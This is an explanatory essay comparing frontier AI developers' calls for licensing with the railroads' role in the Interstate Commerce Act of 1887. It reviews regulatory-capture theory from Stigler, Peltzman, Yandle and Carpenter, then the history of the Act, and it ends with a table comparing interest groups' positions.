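# Do frontier AI developers' calls for licensing resemble the railroads' support for the Interstate Commerce Commission?

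## The comparison and the terms it needs

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly asked governments to regulate them. Critics answer that big firms have asked for regulation before, and that they do so because rules burden large companies less than small ones. The American precedent they usually cite is the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal body Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroad rates, which they say ended up serving the railroads. Others point to the big meatpackers and the federal inspection laws of 1891 and 1906.

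On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also claimed that the company bore the main blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The dispute seems to have grown out of California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to be open about their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to The Decoder (*Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could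 help everyone in the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks left that post in March 2026 and has kept up the attack from the president's science and technology council. When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September, Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own and should stop asking for an approval process and for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). At the end of November, Amodei set out proposals for Congress that included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or releases. Sacks again called the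 plan regulatory capture, this time arguing that the duties are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). For example, an audit that costs $2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a startup with $4 million in sales. Whether a given rule has this effect depends on whether the startup has to obey it.

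Boehm (2024), in *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation*, was answering Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, who had held up the ICC as a model for a new commission over online platforms. Boehm wrote in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that the ICC had "helped entrench a railroad cartel." Wilson (2019), then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, gave much the same warning about Big Tech in *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures*. Neither was writing about companies that wanted to be regulated. The economist Bruce Yandle named the ICC among the precedents when he criticized, in *Reason*'s *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the licensing proposal that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had put to the Senate in 2023.

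By 2026 the argument no longer came from only one political side. On the right, Carney (2026), in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*, treated the companies' requests for regulation as an old habit of big business. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

### The firms and the commission

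Congress created the ICC as the first federal regulatory commission and abolished it in 1995. At first, the commission could hear and investigate complaints and find a rate unreasonable, but it could not set rates and had to go to court to enforce its orders, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (2024). Congress expanded the commission's powers over the next half-century, adding authority over trucking companies in 1935.

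Anyone who invokes the ICC should therefore say which period they mean. Boehm wrote that the railroads and their allies captured the commission quickly, but the episodes he dates are from 1920 and 1935, a generation or two after its founding. Those episodes may well show capture, but they are poor evidence of what the railroads wanted in 1887.

Large meatpackers such as Armour and Swift slaughtered animals in Chicago and a few other centres and shipped the meat across the country in refrigerated rail cars, competing with local butchers. The opinion site OpEdNews (2023) published an attack on Altman that used the packers' case, citing the historian Gabriel Kolko's view that only the biggest packers could afford to comply with the new laws.

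Today's counterparts to the railroads are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Among them, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have most visibly asked for limits. Their costs resemble a railroad's, in that training a model, like laying track, costs a fortune, while answering one more question, like carrying one more ton of wheat, costs little. Some economists and antitrust scholars have concluded that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) describes and rejects that reasoning. The dispute matters because a safety rule does less to shut out rivals in a market that would have ended up with one or two firms anyway.

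### Capture, entrenchment and the units of the law

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator or a law serves the interests of the industry it regulates at the public's expense. A rule that protects the public is not capture, even if the industry strongly supported it.

Critics disagree about when regulation starts to serve the industry. In Boehm's account, taken from the economist Milton Friedman, sincere reformers and interested parties together win a new agency, and the interested parties then influence it until it serves them. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is too weak a word for AI, because an industry doesn't need to capture rules that it created. The definition above covers both accounts, but the evidence for Friedman's would come from an agency's conduct over many years, and the evidence for Carney's from the drafting of the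 statute.

An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market. *Entrenchment* is a lasting gain in an incumbent's position because rivals find it harder to enter or grow. In *The thing about AI I am worried about*, the economist Joshua Gans described how licensing could produce it. A startup with a promising model would have to either go through the licensing process or sell itself to a firm that already holds a licence. Because the process is costly, the startup would probably sell, and at a price that suits the buyer. Gans saw the same pattern in medicine, where small biotechnology firms develop drugs and large pharmaceutical companies, experienced at getting federal approval, hold the stronger position. Entrenchment doesn't have to be planned, and a company that asked for a rule out of honest fear can benefit from it as much as a cynical one.

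*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It gives firms a reason to seek regulation that has little to do with keeping out rivals, because one federal rule may be lighter than several state ones, or at least simpler to follow. The railroads were in a similar situation in 1886, when the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders, which left the job to Congress. AI companies have no such ruling and would need Congress to set the state laws aside. Anthropic has said that Congress should do so only if the federal regime is at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

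The last terms describe whom a rule covers. A *FLOP* is a floating-point operation, one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training computation, counted in FLOP, above which a rule applies. Legislators and companies often cite 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten septillion operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 317 years to do that much arithmetic, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would need under twelve days. The threshold is therefore a rough measure of how much hardware a developer can use. Some proposals add a *revenue gate*, which limits a rule to firms above a stated revenue or research budget. The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 has both. It would cover models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP only if the developer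 earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development, as Quartz (2026) reported.

### From disclosure to permission

*Licensing*, strictly speaking, is a rule that forbids an activity until a regulator permits it. In the AI debate, people tend to apply the word, and the suspicion attached to it, to much milder rules. SB 53, the law behind Sacks's first accusation, has no licensing requirement. It helps to rank the rules by how much say each gives the government over whether a model is released.

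Disclosure duties are the least restrictive kind of rule. They require a developer to publish documents such as a safety framework, which explains how it evaluates catastrophic risks, and a "system card," which describes what a model can do and where it is dangerous. California and New York already require these documents, as Anthropic noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under a disclosure rule alone, officials who dislike what they read cannot stop the release.

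Outside audits add an independent check on what developers report. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which adds independent audits to the duties found in California and New York. In the US House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which large developers would undergo audits twice a year and face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, judged the draft arguably stronger than the state laws but still "not one of pre-market review or licensing," because private auditors would do the checking after training and no agency could veto a release. The draft would require the auditors, but not the AI companies, to hold state licences.

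A government evaluation before release goes a step further, but it need not come with a veto. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate each frontier model before launch. The center could not block the model, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway. The institute was concerned about staffing, because the requirement works only as well as the center keeps pace with releases.

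The next term is a power to block. Anthropic's June framework would let the government stop or delay a deployment that poses a catastrophic risk, and in November Amodei suggested that this power could also cover training.

The licence itself is at the top. *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, from Brookings, quotes Altman asking the Senate in 2023 for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," with the power to revoke licences too.

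A blocking power and a licence differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. The developer may go ahead under a blocking power but must wait under a licence. A licensing agency that is slow, timid or friendly to the incumbents can therefore keep a newcomer out without making a decision that anyone could challenge. The trucking permits of 1935 were licences in this sense. Firms already on the road got their certificates easily, while new firms, in the account Boehm cites, found them extremely hard to get. The original Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required no such permit, so it was not a licensing law by this definition.

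In practice, a power to block comes close to licensing if developers would not dare launch before an official has signalled approval. As written, though, much of what companies and legislators proposed in 2026 stops short of licensing. The likeliest exception comes from OpenAI, where Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in November for limits under which labs would prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold of capability. Whether that amounts to licensing depends on who would judge the proof and whether the lab would have to wait for the decision.

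### Four questions for each case

To say that AI companies are behaving like the railroads is to make several claims at once, and they can come apart.

One point of comparison is what the firms wanted. In Wilson's account of the 1880s, farmers and merchants sought fair rates, while the railroads wanted the state to help them with prices by stopping the secret rebates that kept undermining their cartels. The AI companies say they are asking for licensing because their products could become dangerous. Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" suggests that knowing whether they mean it may settle less than people hope. He argues that laws banning Sunday liquor sales last because Baptists support them on principle and bootleggers support them for the money. One company can easily have both motives, and Yandle allowed that Altman's appeal might be altruistic.

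Firms do not always get the laws they ask for. The railroads had used "pools," agreements to share traffic and so keep rates up, but Congress made pooling of freight illegal in Section 5 of the 1887 Act. So far, the gap between what AI developers have requested and what has become law is even wider. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks from Amodei's September appeal to the end of November.

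Who gained afterwards is also a separate question, and the answer takes time to observe. A statute can hurt an industry at first and protect it decades later, after Congress has amended the law and the regulators have changed, or the reverse can happen.

The last question is whether the public also gained. Proof that large firms profited is not enough to show capture. If inspection helped the big packers sell meat and also kept diseased meat off the market, the definition of capture is not met. The same question can count against rules that favor small firms. Safety advocates have long pointed out that smaller AI models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A revenue threshold that exempts every startup addresses Sacks's complaint about fixed costs, but it also leaves those models outside the rule.

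## Stigler's theory of regulation and its critics

The idea that regulators come to serve the firms they regulate took hold among American political scientists in the 1950s. Samuel Huntington wrote about the decline of the ICC in 1952, and in 1955 Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which commissions start out vigorous and weaken with age. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought instead that most regulated industries had wanted the regulator from the start.

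In the early 1960s, Stigler and Claire Friedland studied electricity rates and concluded that regulation made little difference, because customers and investors could go elsewhere, which left regulators little control over prices. His colleague Sam Peltzman recalled in an essay for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that Stigler gave up this position as evidence from later studies accumulated. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that, "as a rule", industries acquire regulation, and the state designs and runs it mainly to benefit them. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He was arguing against economists who assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, and against anyone who thought politics too erratic to explain.

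### What the state can give an industry

Stigler asked why the powerful oil industry had sought limits on oil imports in the 1960s instead of cash from the federal government. By his figures, the limits cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He answered that new companies would have entered refining to claim a share of any cash payment, until little was left for the original firms. Import quotas handed to existing refiners avoided this problem.

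A cash subsidy is therefore only one thing an industry might want from the state, and often not the best. Stigler thought control over entry was worth more. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. An industry can also ask the state to hold back substitutes for its product and encourage things that people buy along with it. Butter producers, in his example, want less margarine and more bread. Finally, the state can fix prices, which matters even to an industry already closed to new firms, because existing firms may still undercut one another.

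Stigler thought that industries got these benefits partly on terms they would not have chosen. Small firms have votes and local congressmen, so they tend to get more from a regulator than their market share would bring them. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil consumption and the largest only 3.8%. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese also drew attention to this point when they reassessed the article decades later, but it seldom comes up when people accuse large firms of capture. Regulation is also slow and costly. One study that Stigler cited found that federal reviews raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6%. Regulation also gives a say to outsiders, such as towns that object when a railroad wants to close an unprofitable line.

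### Why small groups win

Stigler argued that in a democracy, the many people who pay for a favor often fail to outvote the few who receive it because each of them loses too little to follow the issue. An oil quota that cost $5 billion a year, spread over the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, came to about $25 a person. The same quota could be worth millions to a refiner, but few people would study oil policy to save $25, and even fewer would choose a senator on that basis.

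Elections make the problem worse because a voter has to accept or reject a candidate's whole record, while a shopper can choose product by product. Politicians also need votes and resources, and an organized industry can supply both. Stigler imagined a representative who refused favors to ten large industries. Each would then work to elect someone more obliging, while the public that had benefited would barely notice.

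Industries differ in how well they can campaign for favorable laws. Every firm in an industry gains from such a law whether or not it helped pay for the campaign, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Stigler suspected that concentrated industries, those with a few large firms, would overcome this problem more easily, though he called this only a plausible conjecture.

### Trucks and barbers

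Stigler tested the theory on two sets of state laws, the first of which limited the weight of trucks. By 1930 trucks carried about 4% of intercity freight, and the railroads had already begun to see them as a threat. By the early 1930s every state limited truck dimensions and weight. The railroads' influence was clearest in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served only one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000.

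To see whether the pattern held more widely, Stigler used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay constant. The outcome was each state's weight limit, which he analyzed separately for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, because farmers had political power and would want to use heavy vehicles. He also expected them where the average rail haul was long, because trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, and where roads were good, because heavy trucks would damage them less. All three factors were statistically significant in the direction he predicted.

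The result supports part of Stigler's theory. A legislature that cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the effect of road quality doesn't distinguish between the two views. The effect of rail haul length is harder to explain without the railroads' influence. But even if the railroads did influence the limits, they used the law against another industry, and the truckers who had to obey it did not benefit.

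The second test concerned occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practice a trade without the state's permission. Stigler collected the year each state first regulated entry into various occupations, including barbering and veterinary medicine. If political strength brought licensing, occupations with more members, or with more of them in large cities where they could organize easily, should have won it earlier.

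The results were weak. More than half of the estimates were not statistically significant, and some of those had the wrong sign. The nine significant estimates all had the expected sign. When Stigler pooled the occupations, living in cities was clearly associated with earlier licensing (a t-statistic of 4.0, where about 2 is the usual threshold), but the size of the occupation was not (0.59). He partly blamed the data. For barbers, he had used figures from 1930, although 14 states had licensed them by 1910. He also found that members of licensed occupations had higher incomes than members of unlicensed ones and worked less often for businesses, which would have had a reason to fight licensing. He called this "a modicum of additional support."

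A critique in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago center that bears Stigler's name, faulted him for relying on simple regressions without checking whether the results would hold under a different method. His evidence from two kinds of state law is also a narrow basis for a claim about regulation in general. He took the ICC's bias toward the railroads for granted and did not test for it. In a remark that has long been quoted, he wrote that economists had denounced the commission's pro-railroad policies so often that the complaint had become a cliché, and that it made as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that to get a different commission, reformers would have to change who supported it politically.

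### Peltzman's politician

Stigler's article describes something close to a sale, in which an industry gives votes and money in exchange for a law. Peltzman rebuilt the argument in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) around a politician who wants support from both producers and consumers. Higher prices win support from producers by raising their profits but lose support among consumers. The politician raises the price until a further small increase would lose as much support as it gained.

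A small example shows why this rules out total capture. Suppose that a product costs $20 to make, and that customers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar of the price. With full competition the price would be $20 and the profit zero. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600. If a politician lowers the price to $55, the industry sells 45 units and earns $1,575, a loss of only $25. Consumers gain $212.50, counting both what they save on the first 40 units and the benefit of buying five more. A small cut from the monopoly price therefore helps consumers at almost no cost to the industry, and a politician who needs even a few consumer votes will make one.

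The same logic applies at the low end of the price range. If the price rises from $20 to $25, the industry gains $375 and consumers lose $387.50. The sums are almost equal, but the industry is better organized, so it will probably reward the politician more than consumers punish him. The regulated price should therefore end up between the competitive price and the monopoly price, and how close it comes to either depends on how well each side is organized.

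Peltzman also predicted from this that politicians have the most to gain by regulating industries that would otherwise be very competitive or close to monopoly, since those prices are furthest from the politician's preferred compromise. An industry with a few competing firms already charges something in between. But the model is about prices, and the licensing proposals for AI do not set any, so this prediction may not make the frontier developers poor candidates for capture. Peltzman's account of how the gains are divided applies more easily to AI. A law that helps large firms will often contain something for consumers or small businesses too, so finding such a provision does not prove that the large firms got nothing.

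### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that gives it no subsidy, licence or fixed price, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*.

Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in sales and 25% for a firm with $20 million. If the small firm earned $4 million a year in profit before the rule, it now loses $1 million. It can raise prices, find investors who will accept losses for a while, or close.

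The large firm has also lost $5 million, and whether it comes out ahead depends on how many of the small firm's customers it gains. If the small firm closes and all its customers move to the large firm, which keeps half of each new dollar of revenue as profit, the large firm earns an extra $10 million and ends up $5 million better off. If only a quarter of them move, it earns an extra $2.5 million and ends up $2.5 million worse off. Removing one small competitor may therefore not justify the expense. The large firm has a much stronger incentive to support the rule if the rule also discourages startups that might have become serious rivals, though the value of preventing them is hard to estimate.

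How the cost is divided between the firms matters more than its size. A rule costing 1% of revenue would take $100 million from the large firm and $200,000 from the small one, giving neither an advantage over the other. If the law exempts the small firm, the large one pays its $5 million and gets no protection from that competitor.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's theory explains how a rule of this kind can win public support. He described it in 1983, while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recounted joining a White House council in 1976 to review costly regulations. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose these rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

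Yandle concluded that regulators were keeping down their own costs. A simple, uniform rule is easy to enforce and leaves them few decisions to get wrong, even if it costs the industry more. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less. Companies wanted protection from competition and from new technology. Yandle found an early case in Magna Carta, which required all cloth woven in England to match the dimensions of London cloth, as the London weavers wanted.

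The Baptists who back Sunday closing laws on principle and the bootleggers who back them for profit don't have to meet. Yandle thought such alliances worked best when they addressed a real public concern, so a rule may deserve its moral support and still enrich someone. The details of a rule can therefore be better evidence of the bootleggers' influence than its existence. A strict Baptist might like a law that jailed people for drinking on Sundays as much as one that closed the stores, but the jail law would ruin the bootlegger.

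Yandle did not expect the protection to last forever, because technological change can make rules that once protected firms start to restrict them. AT&T's telephone monopoly weakened as microwave and satellite links opened markets that regulation barred the company from entering. He explained trucking deregulation similarly, arguing that higher fuel prices had made the roundabout routes and empty return trips that came with regulation more costly. This gives followers of Stigler a partial answer to those who ask why Congress deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of his article if industries control their regulators.

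### The case against the theory

Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and historian David Moss have made the most sustained attack on how scholars use the theory. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they argued that economists habitually identified who gained from a regulation and then concluded that the winners had arranged it. Stigler had recommended this method in a 1975 note, writing that the real purpose of a law "should be deduced from the actual effects." But every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find them.

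Carpenter and Moss relied on a close reading of the studies that claimed to find capture. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, for example, found in 1987 that workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South, an effect they called "predation." W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust limits once they had complied with them, and presumed they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss replied that a rule may also survive because the public likes it, or because American laws are hard to change.

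Carpenter and Moss were just as strict about the most famous document about the ICC, an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition, predicting that it would come to share the railroads' views and would shield them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss pointed out that it records what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commissioners later did.

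By Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry captures regulation only if it intends to turn it away from the public interest and acts to do so. They call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, and "weak" if special interests reduce a regulation's benefits but it still does more good than harm. The studies in their book, which covered agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), mostly found limited influence. Carpenter and Moss also argued that industries often want less regulation, and that captured agencies can serve them by failing to enforce the law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that freed the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. Stigler's article focuses on barriers to entry and barely covers that kind of favor.

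Bartel and Thomas, who follow Stigler, anticipated the objection that harm to small firms was an innocent side effect. They answered that the agencies had enforced the rules in ways that made the imbalance worse than necessary, and that Congress had shown no interest in correcting it as the evidence mounted. This is better evidence of intent than the imbalance alone, though Congress could have been indifferent for other reasons. Stigler's followers can also reply that proof of intent is hard to find, because firms rarely write down that they are trying to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring such proof may miss some cases of capture, but think people now find far too many.

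Fifty years after Stigler's article, Peltzman wrote that capture did seem to fit trucking and occupational licensing, but conceded that the wave of environmental and other social regulation under way when the article appeared was hard to dismiss as a few exceptions. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) quotes the passage and comments that capture seems more likely when governments set prices and conditions of entry. A licence to train AI models would be a safety rule, like the social regulation that the theory has trouble explaining, but it would work by controlling entry, like the trucking permits that support the theory.

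The historian William Novak's *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014) disputed the theory's account of the past. Novak argued that Americans had worried about private interests corrupting government since the founding, long before anyone used the word "capture," and that Progressive reformers designed much of their regulation to limit corporate influence. Theorists of capture had tended to portray early reformers as innocents who built agencies without considering who might take them over. Novak was also arguing against the view, associated with Gabriel Kolko, that big business sought and shaped Progressive Era regulation, although that view, despite Novak's title, is the one usually called revisionist. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* summarized Novak as denying that the reformers had neglected institutional design.

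Novak relies on newer histories of the American state and on the reformers' own ideas and laws. These sources are good evidence that the reformers saw the danger, but they can't show whether the precautions worked. A follower of Stigler would also discount the reformers' stated aims and ask who gained. Novak's argument weakens the claim that regulation was a corporate project from the beginning more than it weakens the claim that companies took it over later.

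### Protection without capture

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) uses a mathematical model of drug approval at the FDA to argue that large firms would have an advantage even if the regulator were completely neutral.

In the model, no firm makes better drugs than another, on average, or has more political influence. The regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety, and it can't undo the damage to that reputation once it has approved a dangerous drug. It watches the trials, in which the harm observed by time *t* is

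X(t) = µt + σz(t)

Here µ is the drug's true danger, which the regulator can't see directly, and σz(t) is random noise with an average of zero. Longer trials improve the regulator's estimate of µ, but they also keep patients from a useful drug, and organized patients complain. The regulator approves the drug when its estimate of µ falls below a threshold, which is stricter when the regulator is less certain.

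The first advantage is familiarity. Part of a drug's danger depends on the firm that makes it, including how carefully it runs its factories, and the regulator learns about the firm from each application. In the model, the regulator's uncertainty about a firm, measured as a variance, starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after nine approved drugs. An established firm therefore gets its next drug approved sooner than an equally careful new firm. Up to a point, this holds even when the established firm has a worse safety record than average, because the regulator is less uncertain about it.

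Firms also benefit from being first to treat a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients who have a treatment that works stop lobbying for another. Suppose that 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them. A second drug that cures 70% would then cure only 28,000 of the remaining 40,000. Approving it is worth less to the regulator, so it waits longer than the first drug did, even though it is more effective. (This example leaves out the drugs that the regulator expects to see later, which Carpenter's full model includes.) Large firms tend to reach new markets first, and they can survive a long review that might put a startup with one product and nervous investors out of business.

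Some studies agreed with Carpenter's model. Mary Olson had found that drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 got through review faster if they came from firms with more employees, more research spending and more applications. A 1995 government audit also found shorter reviews for firms that applied more often. Carpenter's point was that these results fit both his model and capture. To tell the two explanations apart, he suggested checking whether larger firms still have an advantage over smaller firms that have made the same number of applications. He wrote that "Stigler was wrong" to infer capture from its effects.

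Carpenter's model takes the flow of new drugs as given, but a strict regulator discourages some firms from developing drugs at all. This matters for entrenchment because looking only at applications misses the firms that gave up. Thomas found in 1990 that the 1962 law requiring drugs to be proved effective had reduced innovation more at small firms than at large ones. Defenders of Stigler can also point out that large firms may benefit from both neutral regulation and political influence, and Carpenter agrees. When he gave large firms political influence in the model, their head start grew.

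Gans worries that licensing would push AI startups to sell themselves to licensed firms. This could happen even if the regulator is cautious rather than corrupt, because a startup that can't get its product approved is in much the same position either way.

### When a rule is likely to entrench incumbents

These arguments point to four features of a rule that make entrenchment more likely. One is a high fixed cost, for the reasons in the $5 million example. This cost has the most effect where small firms have to pay it and compete with large firms for the same customers.

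Control of entry is stronger because it can keep out a well-funded newcomer. It also lets incumbents benefit from delay, and Carpenter's model shows why even an honest regulator might take an extra year to review a newcomer's application.

Incumbents may also write the standards. Legislators have good reason to consult them because they know the technology best, but incumbents naturally propose what they already do. The London weavers did not have to change their looms. If a rule requires tests that the leading firms already run, it costs them little or nothing extra, and the whole burden falls on firms that work differently. A standard that specifies a result but not a method gives newcomers more room.

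Public money can strengthen incumbents' incentive to support regulation if it pays for their compliance. In the earlier example, the large firm needed $5 million in extra profit to benefit from the rule. If the government covers its compliance costs, any customer it gains adds to its profit, so it has a strong reason to support a strict rule. But if the government pays every firm's costs, including those of new firms, small firms no longer bear the fixed cost either, and the rule no longer favors size. Stigler's oil refiners likewise turned down cash because money that any newcomer can claim tends to attract newcomers.

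## Railroads and the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887

Stigler assumed that the Interstate Commerce Commission favored the railroads. Historians and economists have since used managers' letters, share prices and votes in Congress to test whether that was true at its founding. They still disagree, partly because the railroads were dozens of companies with different problems, and their customers were just as divided.

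### Captive towns and rate wars

In the 1880s a merchant sending flour from Chicago to New York could choose among several railroads, and some shippers could also use boats. A farmer in a small town along the way usually had one railroad. Economists call trips between major terminals "long-haul" and trips that begin or end in a smaller place "short-haul", although the number of competitors matters more here than the distance. Railroads charged as much as shippers on each route would pay, so a carload to New York could cost more from a small town than from Chicago, even when the Chicago carload passed through that town.

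Large customers also got rebates, which were secret discounts off the published price. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, farmers shipped too little to bargain for them. The oil refiner John D. Rockefeller became the best-known beneficiary.

The long routes gave the railroads trouble because most of their costs were fixed. Suppose a railroad needs $1,000 from each train, of which $400 pays for coal, crew and other costs of the trip, and $600 goes toward the debt on the track. If a train would otherwise stand idle, the railroad gains by carrying a load for $500, which leaves $100 for the debt. Its rivals have similar debts and the same reason to cut rates. Rates between Chicago and the East Coast therefore swung widely and could fall below what the railroads needed to stay solvent.

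Railroads formed pools to stop this, but courts would generally not enforce the agreements, and a member could cheat by giving rebates. The cartel of lines between Chicago and the East, the Joint Executive Committee, kept breaking down into rate wars. The Southern Railway and Steamship Association was much more stable.

Farmers in the Granger movement won state laws regulating railroads. Iowa's legislature set freight rates in 1874, and the Supreme Court upheld this kind of state regulation in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). But in the *Wabash* case (1886), the Court ruled that states could not regulate interstate rates. The case concerned an Illinois law against charging more for a shorter trip than a longer one.

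### What the Act required

President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887. It covered rail transport of goods and passengers across state or national borders, but not within a single state.

Section 1 required every charge to be "reasonable and just" but gave no method for deciding what that meant. Section 2 outlawed rebates, so a railroad could no longer charge one customer less than another for a similar service at the same time. Section 3 prohibited "undue or unreasonable preference" for any person, company, town or type of traffic. It also required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines on fair terms, which helped small railroads that depended on larger ones. Railroads did not have to share tracks or terminals with competitors.

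Section 4 was the short-haul clause. If a railroad charged 25 cents to carry a hundred pounds of grain from Chicago to New York, it could not charge more to carry the same load to New York from a town in Ohio on the same line. The clause applied only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", and the commission could grant exceptions in special cases.

Section 5 banned pooling and treated each day of an illegal pool as a separate offense. Section 6 required railroads to print their rates, keep copies at every depot and charge exactly the printed rates. A railroad had to give ten days' notice before raising a rate, but it could lower one immediately if it posted the change.

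These price lists were useful to the railroads as well as their customers, because every railroad could now see what its rivals charged. Congress had banned cartel agreements, but it had also outlawed the secret discounts that railroads used to cheat on them. However, a railroad could still start a rate war openly, without advance notice.

Section 11 created a five-member commission. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to the same party. Nobody who worked for a railroad or owned railroad stocks or bonds could serve. These rules support Novak's argument that reformers of the period worried about capture and tried to prevent it.

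Anyone could complain to the commission, even without having lost money. The commission could demand documents and order a railroad to stop a practice or compensate a customer. If the railroad disobeyed and the commission sued, the court had to treat the commission's findings as correct unless the railroad could disprove them. The court could then fine the company up to $500 a day. A customer could either complain to the commission or sue for damages, but not both.

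None of the Act's 24 sections required railroads to hold a licence. The Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce had discussed the idea in its January 1886 report, in a short passage headed "A System of Licenses" on ways to make railroads publish their rates, but Congress did not adopt it. In 1888 a new company could lay track beside an existing line without asking the commission, and new lines did not need federal permission until 1920. In today's terms the Act was closest to a disclosure law, with price rules and an agency that could take offenders to court.

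### Reagan's bill and Cullom's

Congress considered more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years before passing the act, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, led the campaign in the House for over a decade. Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican, sponsored the Senate's bill.

Reagan wanted a list of specific prohibitions that shippers could enforce in state and federal courts. *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* (Olmstead and Rhode 2019) finds in the record of the 1884 debate that he opposed a commission with broad discretion because he feared the railroads would capture it. Cullom wanted a commission and wanted to let railroads pool traffic. *Congress and Railroad Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal 1994) partly agrees with Reagan, describing an "independent" commission as "likely to be favorable to the railroads."

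The economists Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast divided the interested parties into railroads, short-haul shippers and long-haul shippers. Compared with what each group wanted, the final law was a mixed result.

| Issue | Railroads | Short-haul shippers | Long-haul shippers | The 1887 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Wanted it legal | Opposed it | Opposed it | Banned it |
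| Short-haul clause | Opposed it | Wanted it | Had reason to fear higher rates | Included it, with exceptions |
| Enforcement | Preferred a commission | Preferred the courts | Preferred the courts | Created a commission that needed the courts |

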